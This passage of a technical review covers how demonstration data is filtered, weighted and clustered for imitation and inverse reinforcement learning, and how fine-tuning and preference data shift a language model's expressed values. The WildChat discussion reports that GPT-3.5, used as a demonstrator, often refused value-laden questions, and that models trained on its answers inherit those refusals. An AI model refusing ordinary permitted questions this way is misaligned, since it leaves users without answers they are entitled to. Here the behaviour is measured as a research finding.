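An influence function estimates what would happen to the trained policy if one demonstration had slightly more weight. In the version that Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, use for robots, the influence of demonstration $i$ is

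$$\Psi_i = -\,\nabla_\theta J^\top \left[\nabla_\theta^2 L\right]^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell_i.$$

The terms are easiest to follow from right to left:

- $\nabla_\theta \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on demonstration $i$. With the minus sign, it points in the direction that would make the policy fit that demonstration better.
- $\nabla_\theta^2 L$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss $L$. Its inverse converts the gradient into the change that retraining would produce, given how strongly the rest of the data resists a move in each direction.
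- $\nabla_\theta J$ is the gradient of the expected return $J$, the policy's average score at the task. Multiplying by it shows whether the change would help.

For example, four drivers approach a crossing and brake with force 1, 1, 0.6 and 0. The learner has one parameter $\theta$, how hard it brakes, and minimizing squared error sets it to their average, 0.65. The return is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\theta)^2$, which is highest at full braking. At $\theta = 0.65$, the gradient of the return is 0.35 and the Hessian of the average loss is 1. The driver who did not brake has a loss gradient of 0.65, so that driver's influence on the return is $-0.35 \times 0.65$, or about −0.23. Each driver who braked fully has an influence of about +0.12.

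The method predicts the effect of removing a demonstration by reversing the sign of that demonstration's influence and dividing by the number of demonstrations. For the driver who did not brake, the predicted improvement in return is 0.057. Retraining on the other three drivers improves it by 0.052. The prediction is approximate because the formula describes a tiny change in a demonstration's weight, and removal is a large change. CAIL's trial step makes a similar calculation, with a ranking loss in place of the return and no Hessian.

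Nobody knows the formula for a real robot's return, so Agia and colleagues run the trained policy and score each attempt +1 for success and −1 for failure. They then calculate how each demonstration affected the probability of the actions taken, and rate it highly if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. They report that less than 33 per cent of the robomimic data, chosen this way, can be enough to train a state-of-the-art diffusion policy.

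Other groups have reported conflicting results for CUPID. In Sojib and colleagues' eight settings it averaged 53 per cent, worse than no filtering. It did well in *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), where it chose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations to supplement ten real ones. Average success on three real-robot tasks was 73 per cent with CUPID's selection, compared with 26 per cent with either a random selection or all the simulated data. CUPID's scores may have been less reliable in Sojib and colleagues' tests because the unfiltered policy sometimes succeeded in only 5 per cent of attempts, which left few successes to base the scores on.

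Zhu and colleagues point out that scoring each demonstration separately can result in selecting many that teach the same thing. Their method also favours demonstrations whose effects differ from those already chosen, and it reached 86 per cent.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, published a simpler method, QoQ, in March 2026. It measures influence on a small validation set of desirable demonstrations, $V$, and needs no Hessian. The score of a training step is

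$$\max_{(s',a') \in V} \; g(s',a')^\top g(s,a),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the action's log-probability, rescaled to length 1. The score is high if training on the step would change the policy in nearly the same direction as training on some validation step. Lee and colleagues use the closest match instead of the average because a validation step that shows the robot placing an object reveals little about how well it reaches for one.

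On a robomimic set with 100 successful demonstrations and 100 in which the operator threw the can outside the bin, training on QoQ's selection gave a success rate of 99.2 per cent, compared with 76.0 per cent for the best competing filter. When a real robot had to grasp a banana, the rates were 86.7 and 56.7 per cent. The competing filters select training data that resembles the validation data, and Lee and colleagues did not test QoQ against CUPID or DemInf. QoQ also benefited from keeping exactly as many demonstrations as there were successes, a number that a curator may not know.

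All ten validation demonstrations in these tests showed the task done correctly. When demonstrators disagree about the aim, as the doctors do, whoever picks the validation demonstrations sets the standard for the whole dataset, much as the judge does in CAIL.

### An audit of seven filters

Each filter's inventors test it on their own data, so *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) compared seven filters on the same simulated task, in which a robot arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. Bedi used a program to generate correct demonstrations, then damaged 40 per cent of them. In one test the defects were subtle, such as shaky movements or a recording cut short. In the other, the gripper opened on the way to the goal and dropped the object.

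Four of the filters use only the actions or summary statistics of them. Smoothness is another name for SAL, entropy scores varied actions higher, isolation forest flags statistical outliers, and the ensemble combines several action statistics. A fifth, length, measures how long the recording is. The other two also use the states. Nearest neighbours compares each demonstration with the most similar ones, and trajectory alignment compares it with the average path. Every policy was trained on 150 demonstrations, so the amount of data could not affect the comparison. A dash marks a success rate that Bedi does not report.

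| Filter | Accuracy, subtle defects | Success, subtle defects | Accuracy, dropped object | Success, dropped object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | 1.00 | 72.0% | 1.00 | 62.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.87 | – | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.53 | – | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 71.3% | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Length | 0.63 | 56.7% | 0.50 | 38.7% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 70.0% | 0.24 | 27.3% |
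| Ensemble | 0.00 | 56.0% | 0.29 | 32.0% |
| Entropy | 0.00 | 41.3% | 0.47 | 30.7% |
| No filter | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |

When the poor demonstrations had subtle defects, the best filter raised success from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, almost as high as perfect filtering. When they dropped the object, the best filter raised success by 12.0 points, to only 48.0 per cent. This closed 45 per cent of the 26.7-point gap between no filtering and perfect filtering, although the paper describes it as a third. The smoothness and ensemble filters tended to rate demonstrations that dropped the object above correct ones. Policies trained on their selections did worse than the policy trained without filtering, but the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

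Bedi attributes the difference between the two tests to the way cloning averages demonstrations. Averaging largely cancels slips, such as the shaky movements, but not consistent mistakes, such as opening the gripper early.

The success rates are less reliable than the accuracy figures. Bedi trained each policy three times and tested it 50 times per run, and some results varied by 20 points between runs. With subtle defects, the ensemble ranked almost every damaged demonstration above almost every correct one, yet the policy trained on its selection did slightly better than the unfiltered one. Smoothness was no better than chance at finding the damage, but its policy did nearly as well as isolation forest's. For the dropped object, length was also no better than chance, so trajectory alignment's 37.3 per cent is no better than random selection would give.

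Bedi also injected the defects instead of collecting them from real operators. The structural defect was chosen to be visible mainly in the robot's path, so filters that use only actions were likely to miss it. The clearest result is that the nearest-neighbours filter detected most of the damage but recovered less than half of the lost performance.

In a follow-up on a more realistic simulator, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) used 80 demonstrations, including 64 in which a robot dropped a bowl. A policy trained on all 80 succeeded 3 per cent of the time, and one trained on only the 16 correct demonstrations succeeded 93 per cent of the time. The most accurate filter, with an accuracy of 0.80, produced a policy that succeeded 13 per cent of the time. Trajectory alignment had an accuracy of 0.64, but its policy succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

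But 64 of the 80 demonstrations were defective and every filter kept 60, so even a perfect ranking would have left 44 defective ones. If a policy trained on all 80 almost always fails, and one trained on 60 that include at least 44 defective ones almost always succeeds, the learner must be close to a tipping point, where a few demonstrations near the cut-off could decide the outcome. The policy trained on the nearest-neighbour selection averaged 59 per cent, with a standard deviation of 42 points over three runs. The follow-up is good evidence that accuracy alone does not predict how the policy will perform, but weak evidence about which filter is best.

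### When correct behaviour looks unusual

Isolation forest did not improve the policy in the follow-up, because it treated the correct demonstrations as anomalies. Closing the gripper on the bowl takes a large, sudden action, which is statistically unusual. After dropping the bowl, the robot keeps moving with its gripper almost still, which looks ordinary. TED had a similar problem in Bassi's machine-generated data. Its smooth curve fitted successful demonstrations badly because they contained a large movement to reach and lift the can. The curve fitted well in the failed example that Bassi examined, where the hand hovered while the gripper opened and closed repeatedly.

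Important steps can also be hard to predict. In Hejna and colleagues' nut demonstrations, the mutual information was lowest around grasping, even for the better operators. A filter that discarded individual steps would have kept the easy movement toward the nut and removed much of the grasp. When Lee and colleagues selected individual steps by influence score, they instead got too many grasps and too few of the movements leading up to them.

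Both groups avoid this by averaging the scores and keeping or discarding whole demonstrations. However, one bad moment can then remove a long stretch of good behaviour. Averaging also doesn't help when a demonstration is unusual throughout. If 5 doctors in 100 ask the patient first, a filter that removes outliers may discard all their answers because they are rare, just as it would discard a rare mistake.

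### A small weight or none

A low weight may keep some of what a filter throws away. For a policy that can represent any probabilities, the weighted loss is lowest when

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, a_i = a} w_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where both sums include only the demonstrations that reach state $s$. In the earlier case of 30 mistaken demonstrators in 100, giving those 30 a weight of 0.1 cuts the error rate from 30 to about 4 per cent.

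Suppose that only those 30 ever drop the can, and that they all know how to pick it up again. In the states after a drop, every demonstration has the same weight, so the weights cancel and the policy copies the recovery as it would at full weight. If a filter removed the 30, the policy would have no recovery to copy. In a real network, states share parameters and training time is limited, so the policy would probably learn the recovery less well at low weight. The recovery is still worth learning, because cloned policies do drift into states that good demonstrators avoid. Sojib and colleagues give the same reason for keeping some non-expert data, even from failed attempts.

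The robomimic results fit this argument, since adding the worst operators' data raised the success rate of the learner with memory from 66.0 to 73.3 per cent on the nut task. They don't show whether recoveries caused the gain or whether the extra data would have helped without them. In Cao and colleagues' weighting experiments, too, a compromise between imitating a few demonstrations and treating all of them alike worked better than either extreme. None of the filtering studies here directly compared graded weights with a filter based on the same scores.

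The case for filtering is stronger when someone can check the outcome. In Bassi's test, keeping only the successful demonstrations raised the success rate from 38 to 89 per cent, and no motion score did nearly as well. Giving the failures a low weight would have been a poor substitute, because they outnumbered the successes by more than four to one. Even at a weight of 0.1 each, they would have made up about 30 per cent of the total weight.

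A policy's failures can help select the demonstrations to train on. In a test with a cabinet door, Lee and colleagues ran a policy 20 times and got 5 successes and 15 failures. They scored each training demonstration by its similarity to the successes minus its similarity to the failures. A policy trained on the 100 highest-scoring demonstrations opened the door more often than one trained on all 150.

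## Can behaviour show whether a demonstrator is mistaken or wants something else?

Weights and filters rate every demonstration on a single scale of how much it is worth copying, which suits demonstrators who all want the same result. If they want different things, the learner first has to work out what each of them is trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by looking for a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour a sensible choice. T-REX gets its reward function from a judge's ranking, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has no judge and assumes that people act fairly effectively on what they want.

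*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a walker who crosses a small grid by a shortest path that misses all the puddles. The reward function assigns one value each to the goal, the puddles and ordinary ground. A reward of zero everywhere would make this path optimal, but also every other path. The reward function that makes this path most probable gives the goal the highest reward and puddles a lower reward than ordinary ground. The walker may have missed the puddles by luck, but the path is more likely if the walker dislikes them.

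Turning a reward function into probabilities requires a model of how people choose. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use the Boltzmann model:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a')}}$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the reward function, and $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Training maximises the same weighted log-likelihood as behaviour cloning, except that the policy must pursue a reward.

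### Three drivers and two aims

When demonstrators have several aims and nobody has labelled the recordings, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use the EM algorithm, which Dawid and Skene applied to medical observers:

1. Choose a number of groups. Give each group $j$ a random reward function $\theta_j$ and a share $\rho_j$ of the demonstrations.
2. For each demonstration $i$, calculate the probability $z_{ij}$ that it belongs to group $j$.
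3. Set each share to the average of that group's probabilities, and refit its reward function with $z_{ij}$ as the weight of demonstration $i$.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.

The probability in the second step is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \prod_{(s,a) \in i} \pi_{\theta_j}(a \mid s)}{\sum_k \rho_k \prod_{(s,a) \in i} \pi_{\theta_k}(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose three drivers each come up behind a slow lorry ten times. Driver A overtakes eight times, B seven times and C twice. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encounters are independent, staying back has zero reward, and $\beta$ is 1. A driver whose reward for overtaking is $\theta$ then overtakes with probability $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$. The algorithm starts with two groups of equal size. One has a reward of 0.41 for overtaking, which corresponds to overtaking 60 per cent of the time, and the other has a reward of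 −0.41, which corresponds to 40 per cent.

Driver A's record is more probable in the faster group by a factor of

$$\frac{0.6^8 \times 0.4^2}{0.4^8 \times 0.6^2} = 1.5^6 \approx 11.4,$$

so A belongs there with probability 11.4/12.4, or 0.92. The same calculation gives 0.84 for B and 0.08 for C. With these weights, the faster group overtakes 73 per cent of the time and the slower one 31 per cent, and the rewards become 0.99 and −0.79. The sharper contrast makes the next assignment more confident.

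| Driver | Times overtaking | Probability of faster group, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.995 | 0.9998 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| C | 2 of 10 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

The groups settle at overtaking rates of about 75 and 20 per cent. Cloning all three drivers together would give 57 per cent, which suits none of them. The algorithm doesn't label the groups "speed" and "caution". A person has to look at the groups and name them, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did in one of their tests. Even then, Driver C may love speed and have misjudged the gaps in the traffic.

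In a larger test, someone drove a simulated car in four styles. The first avoided collisions and stayed on the road, and the second only avoided collisions. The third hit every car while staying on the road, and the fourth hit every car whether or not it stayed on the road. A method that estimates expertise would presumably rate the last two as poor driving, but here they count as competent driving with an unusual aim.

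To help a new driver, the learner uses a short sample of their driving to estimate how likely they are to belong to each group. It then averages the groups' reward functions, weighted by those probabilities, and plans for the average. For a driver who avoided only collisions, this worked better than learning from the sample alone or treating all the recordings as one person's. But because of the averaging, a learner that can't tell whether someone wants to avoid collisions or cause them may treat collisions as neutral.

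### How many aims are there?

The number of groups is a guess in this method. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, avoided fixing it by using a Dirichlet process, a probability model that always leaves room for another group. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined the same idea with neural-network rewards. Before looking at what a demonstrator did, their method gives these probabilities:

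$$P(\text{join group } k) = \frac{M_k}{M - 1 + \alpha}, \qquad P(\text{start a new group}) = \frac{\alpha}{M - 1 + \alpha}$$

Here $M$ is the number of demonstrations, $M_k$ is the number of other demonstrations already in group $k$, and $\alpha$ sets how readily new groups form. The method then multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the recorded actions under that group's policy.

Suppose drivers A and B already form a group that overtakes 75 per cent of the time, and a possible new group would overtake half the time. C's record is about 114 times as probable under the new group as under the existing one. If $\alpha$ is 1, C starts a new group with probability 0.98. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the probability is 0.36. With a hundred encounters in the same proportions instead of ten, C would almost certainly start a new group for either value of $\alpha$. When there is little data, the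 choice of $\alpha$ can therefore determine the number of groups.

Even when the evidence supports splitting demonstrators into groups, the groups may not have different aims. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, point out that separate groups may be a sign that the reward function is missing a feature. If driver C was always towing a caravan and the recordings left this out, one reward function that included the caravan might explain all three drivers.

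The EM algorithm can also stop at a poor solution. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, found solutions that explained the demonstrations well but had bad reward functions. Their method starts by grouping demonstrations with similar features, and they prove that this starting point is nearly optimal if the groups are far enough apart. They applied the method to taxi journeys, where drivers may take different routes between the same two places because one passenger wants to save money and another wants to save time.

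### Separating styles without a reward

A learner can separate ways of behaving without asking what they are for. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, extended adversarial imitation by giving the policy an extra input, a code $c$, which the learner draws at random before each attempt and keeps until the end. A second network, $Q$, tries to guess the code from the behaviour, and training rewards the policy when the guess is right. Formally, the policy maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the trajectory $\tau$:

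$$\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid \tau)] + H(c) \leq I(c;\tau)$$

This term keeps the policy from ignoring the code by requiring each code to produce recognisably different behaviour. The usual classifier keeps the behaviour close to the demonstrations.

Li and colleagues tested InfoGAIL on 80 recordings of a driver passing another car on the left or the right. Without labels, it assigned 81.9 per cent of the recorded steps to the correct side, compared with 90.8 per cent for a network trained on the labels. A policy trained by plain adversarial imitation passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. With InfoGAIL, a user can pick a side by setting the code, which is a good solution when drivers disagree only about the route.

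Li and colleagues set the number of codes and their frequencies in advance. If two codes are equally likely but 70 per cent of the recordings pass on the left, the codes cannot fully separate left from right and still match the data. At best, all the recordings under one code would pass on the left, along with 40 per cent of those under the other. The codes also have no fixed meaning. Li and colleagues say a code might capture either a level of expertise or a preference for a strategy, so it could just as well separate good drivers from bad ones.

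### Grouping by behaviour first

InfoGAIL sorts behaviour and learns to imitate it at the same time, so when it does badly it is hard to tell which part failed. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, February 2026) separates the two steps. Its method first trains a network to compress each trajectory into a short vector, so that different views and segments of one trajectory end up close together and other trajectories end up further away. It then connects each trajectory to its nearest neighbours, looks for tightly connected groups without needing to know how many there are, and only then learns a reward function for each group.

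Mone and colleagues compared this with Ess-InfoGAIL, a successor to InfoGAIL that needs the number of groups and a few labelled examples. The table also includes k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, applied to the raw trajectories. Both were given the correct number of groups. The scores show how well the groups matched the true aims, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

| Simulated robot | True aims | Behaviour-first | Ess-InfoGAIL | K-means |
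|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Pushing arm | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Two-legged walker | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| One-legged hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Running robot | 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The behaviour-first method also produced significantly better policies than Ess-InfoGAIL on all five robots. Its advantage is clearest when the number of aims is unknown. With twelve groups instead of three, Ess-InfoGAIL's score on the hopper fell from 1.00 to 0.42. The pushing arm and the hopper were easy cases, since k-means sorted their demonstrations perfectly too.

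On the reaching arm, the new method found twelve groups for six goals because it split the demonstrations for each goal by whether the elbow bent up or down. Mone and colleagues count this as a discovery, which it is for someone who wants to control the elbow, but it is an error for anyone trying to learn what the demonstrators were aiming for. The twelve reward functions were on average 0.71 from the true ones, where 0 means perfect agreement, which was further than Ess-InfoGAIL's 0.62 with six groups. Combining the two elbow positions for each goal reduced the distance to 0.54, but this requires knowing which groups share a goal.

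All the demonstrations came from policies trained for a particular goal, and the method assumes that each trajectory is optimal for some aim. If a clumsy operator kept dropping a can beside the bin, those trajectories might form a separate group, and inverse reinforcement learning would search for a reward that favours dropping it there. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) treats differing aims and differing quality as separate problems in data from classrooms and hospitals. Adding poor demonstrations made the learned policies worse unless the method also had a ranking of their quality.

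### What does Alice want?

To tell whether a demonstrator is mistaken or wants something else, we need a way to distinguish a failed attempt at one thing from a successful attempt at another. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win the money and judge from the cards that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call is consistent with both explanations, even though the two aims are opposites.

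To generalise this, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to work backwards to two unknowns. At least three kinds of explanation always fit, as in the case of a driver who brakes at a crossing:

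| Explanation | Reward for braking | Reward for driving on | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Rule-following | 0 | 0 | Brakes whatever the rewards are |

The proof defines an opposite planner for any planner $p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Giving the opposite planner the opposite reward reverses the sign twice, so $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. This is the same exchange as that of good and bad drivers in the mixture models, with rewards in place of expertise levels. The rule-follower ignores the reward function, so any reward, whatever its size or content, is compatible with any behaviour.

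An assistant that acts on the wrong reward could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

### More observation and simpler explanations

Watching people in new situations resolves some ambiguities. If a walker takes a dry path, an observer can move the puddles and see whether the walker goes around them. This works if the observer knows the walker is rational. In Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, however, the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The rational and anti-rational explanations predict the same behaviour in each one, so no experiment can distinguish between them.

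A mistaken demonstrator and one who wants something else can behave in the same way. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob for money, can see his cards, and folds a winning hand. Most people would conclude that she wants Bob to win, which assumes that she can tell her hand wins and acts on what she wants. But she would also fold if she wanted the money and always did the opposite of what would get it.

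Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, where an explanation is a planner and a reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the person's policy, so the program for an explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The rule-follower explanation needs only the policy's program and an instruction to follow it, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. So is the explanation that the person is rational and wants only to do exactly what they do.

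A realistic explanation probably needs more detail, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate, and why they have less effect on what people will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to expect this but offer it as a conjecture. The result about opposite rewards is firmer. Turning an explanation into its opposite takes two minus signs, so in any reasonable programming language both have almost the same length. Even if the true explanation were the shortest, its opposite would be almost as short.

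Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and conclude that they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. A follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that simple assumptions of this kind can be enough to find a reasonable reward function. The difficulty is choosing which ones to build in. Assuming that people are more rational than anti-rational rules out the idea that a driver who brakes wants to crash but is bad at it. But it does not settle whether a doctor who recommends a risky operation has misjudged the risk or thinks it worth taking.

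### What the replies assume

One reply is to measure people's biases where their aims are known. Shah and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2019. It learns a model of the planner from examples with known rewards, or starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann call the method a promising first try in a later revision of their paper.

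If we know what demonstrators are really aiming for in some tasks, we can measure their biases there and correct for them in other tasks, provided the biases stay the same. Suppose a driver on a test track is told that only lap time counts. The best place to brake is 20 metres before a bend, but the driver brakes at 30. If the same driver brakes 45 metres before a bend on a public road, and the bias is still ten metres, the driver was aiming for 35. But the driver may have braked early on the track to spare the tyres. In that case the extra ten metres were deliberate, and the correction removes something the driver wants. Similarly, if a medical test always treats the longest life as the correct answer, a doctor who asks the patient first will appear biased.

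Skalse and Abate ask how wrong a model of human choice can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they accept that every model of human behaviour will contain errors and look for exact conditions under which the standard models tolerate them.

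The drivers behind the lorry show why some errors matter more than others. For someone who overtakes 75 per cent of the time, the Boltzmann model requires $\beta\theta = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. The reward for overtaking is then 1.1 if $\beta$ is 1, and 2.2 if $\beta$ is 0.5. The driver prefers overtaking in both cases, so confusing these two values does no harm. But if $\beta$ is −1, the reward is −1.1 and the preference reverses. Conditions like Skalse and Abate's are useful to a curator who already has some idea of how the demonstrators depart from the model. The curator can't learn this from behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits either sign of $\beta$ equally well.

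Asking people what they meant is more direct, and it often works. A doctor who clicked on the wrong treatment will probably say so, while one who recommends it on principle will defend it. A doctor with a false belief about survival rates will also defend the recommendation, but a curator can look up the rates and ask again. The theorem still applies, because an answer is also behaviour and someone has to assume it is sincere, though that seems reasonable for most doctors.

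However, what people say about their own values can change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the order of the questions changed the answers. In others, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A curator who relies on interviews therefore has to decide whether to believe people's first answers or the ones they give after discussion.

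### Choosing between the groups

Suppose the inference has succeeded, and the curator knows that all the doctors are competent, with 60 per cent pursuing the longest life and 40 per cent pursuing what the patient wants. These shares reflect only whose answers the curator collected. Averaging the reward functions, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do for a new driver, may not be a neutral compromise. If the first group's reward is 1 for operating and 0 for asking, and the second group's is the reverse, the average is 0.6 for operating and 0.4 for asking, so the learner operates.

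Doubling the second group's rewards would leave its preferences unchanged, but asking would now score 0.8 and the learner would ask. The scale of a reward function doesn't affect which action is best for a single person, but it can decide the outcome of an average over people, and behaviour does not reveal how one group's rewards compare with another's. Fixing $\beta$ at the same value for everyone does not solve this, because the learner then infers larger rewards for people who choose more consistently. With $\beta$ at 1, doctors who ask first 99 per cent of the time get a reward of 4.6 for asking, and doctors who operate 75 per cent of the time get 1.1 for operating. The average strongly favours the smaller group's choice because that group is more consistent, although its consistency does not show how much its members care or whether they are right.

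The learner could instead follow whichever aim the user has, as a taxi driver does for a passenger in a hurry. For a medical chatbot, this would mean deciding that the patient's aim counts for more than the hospital's. The learner would also need limits, since few people would want a car to help a driver who is trying to hit other cars. Sorting the demonstrators by aim does not show which aims to serve. A curator could set the limits alone or ask the public.

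## How do the chosen demonstrations change the values a language model expresses?

A language model that learns to reproduce people's answers also learns the positions those answers take, even if the curator who chose them gave no thought to the writers' aims. These positions show up later in the model's expressed values, meaning the positions it takes when a question calls for a value judgement. Any measurement of these values depends on the test's questions and scoring rule.

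### Two datasets and a question about immigration

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked when expressed values change by saving copies of four models at intervals during training and asking every copy the same 550 questions. The questions came from people in 75 countries and covered 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each copy answered each question five times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers averaged these probabilities over each topic to get a share for each stance, and the three shares add up to 1. The drift in a stance is its share after training minus its share before.

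Bhatia and colleagues used two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen 3, all base models, which have only learned to continue text. They fine-tuned these models on two public datasets. WildChat has about 256,000 examples from real conversations between users and a chatbot. Alpaca has about 47,000 examples that a language model generated from 175 human-written ones. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political opinions.

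Training on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers Llama-3-3B gave on immigration by 0.38, and the share was already close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01, but raised the supportive share by 0.15. WildChat also led to more neutral answers on other topics, and Alpaca to more supportive ones.

The datasets differ in the same way. Among the examples most similar to the test questions, the judge rated 72.3 per cent of WildChat's as neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's as supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62 per cent were refusals rather than even-handed answers, which implies that roughly 45 per cent of all WildChat's answers on these topics were refusals. The demonstrator was GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that often declined such questions, so a curator who chooses WildChat for its realistic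 questions also gets these refusals.

WildChat and Alpaca also differ in size and in the kinds of questions they contain, so the comparison does not prove that the stance of the answers caused the difference. But stance is the most likely explanation, because each model moved toward the profile of its own dataset.

### Why later training changed little

Developers usually follow supervised fine-tuning with preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms:

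- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) has no separate scoring model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the probabilities the model started with.
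- SimPO also works directly on the pairs, but ignores the starting probabilities and aims for a fixed margin between the two answers.

Training on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, reportedly caused "minimal to no" change in values. That slightly understates the change, since on UltraFeedback SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, but no stance on abortion moved by more than 0.13.

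Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets differ in values. Suppose both answers in a pair favour more immigration, but the chosen one is better organised. Training on the pair teaches the model to organise its answers, not to change its position. They call the difference in stance between the two answers the value gap, and it was very small for most pairs.

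To test this, they built a dataset with a large gap in values between paired answers. For each of 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The chosen answer was always the supporting one in the first version of the dataset and always the opposing one in the second. On immigration, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's supportive share by 0.53 with the first version and its opposing share by 0.46 with the second. On abortion, the increases were 0.84 and 0.90. Preference optimisation can therefore overturn the values a model learned in fine-tuning, provided the answers in each pair express different values.

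PPO and SimPO moved the same model much less, by at most 0.08 and 0.15 on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty and SimPO's margin. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 20 times as high for DPO as for the other two, and this could account for much of the difference. In another of their models, PPO raised opposition to climate action by 0.42, compared with 0.11 for DPO. The evidence that the value gap matters is much stronger than the evidence about which algorithm changes values most.

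### Large changes in Olmo 3

A July 2026 study of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released every training stage and all the data, seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers scored the 7-billion-parameter version on 265 values after each stage and found large changes during DPO.

The test has 43,960 queries, each of which requires a choice between two values without naming them. A judge model compares the answer with a set of sample answers and rates from 0 to 6 how strongly the answer favours each value. The value with the higher rating wins. A statistical model then turns the wins and losses into one score per value, using the same formula that T-REX uses to learn rewards from ranked demonstrations.

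Olmo's values changed most during its second round of fine-tuning, which taught it to follow instructions, and during DPO. They changed less during an earlier round that taught it to reason. Reinforcement learning at the end changed them least, probably because it rewarded only answers that a program could verify. The second round of fine-tuning, whose data included safety examples, raised values such as age-appropriateness. DPO then lowered these and raised values such as luxury and sexual freedom.

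The value gap can reconcile the two studies. A pair of answers may express the same view on immigration but differ in whether they help with a risky request. The Olmo test is very sensitive to that difference because the top-rated sample answer for many of its values is a refusal. A model that becomes more willing to answer will therefore score lower on many values at once.

Bhatia and colleagues' test counts refusals as neutral, so the same change would appear there as a drop in the neutral share. In their UltraFeedback results, that share fell by between 0.05 and 0.24 under all three algorithms on each of the three topics they tabulated. Both studies may have recorded the same shift from refusing to answering, which looks large on one test and small on the other. This is an inference, since neither group ran its test on the other's models.

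When the researchers trained Olmo on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, it became less safe, although the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones. The researchers point out that even the chosen answers were much less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself. A curator would therefore need to compare the chosen answers with the model's own as well as with the rejected ones.

### Predicting the change from the data

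The Olmo researchers also tried to predict these changes before training. Their method represents both the examples and the values as lists of numbers, then checks how well they line up:

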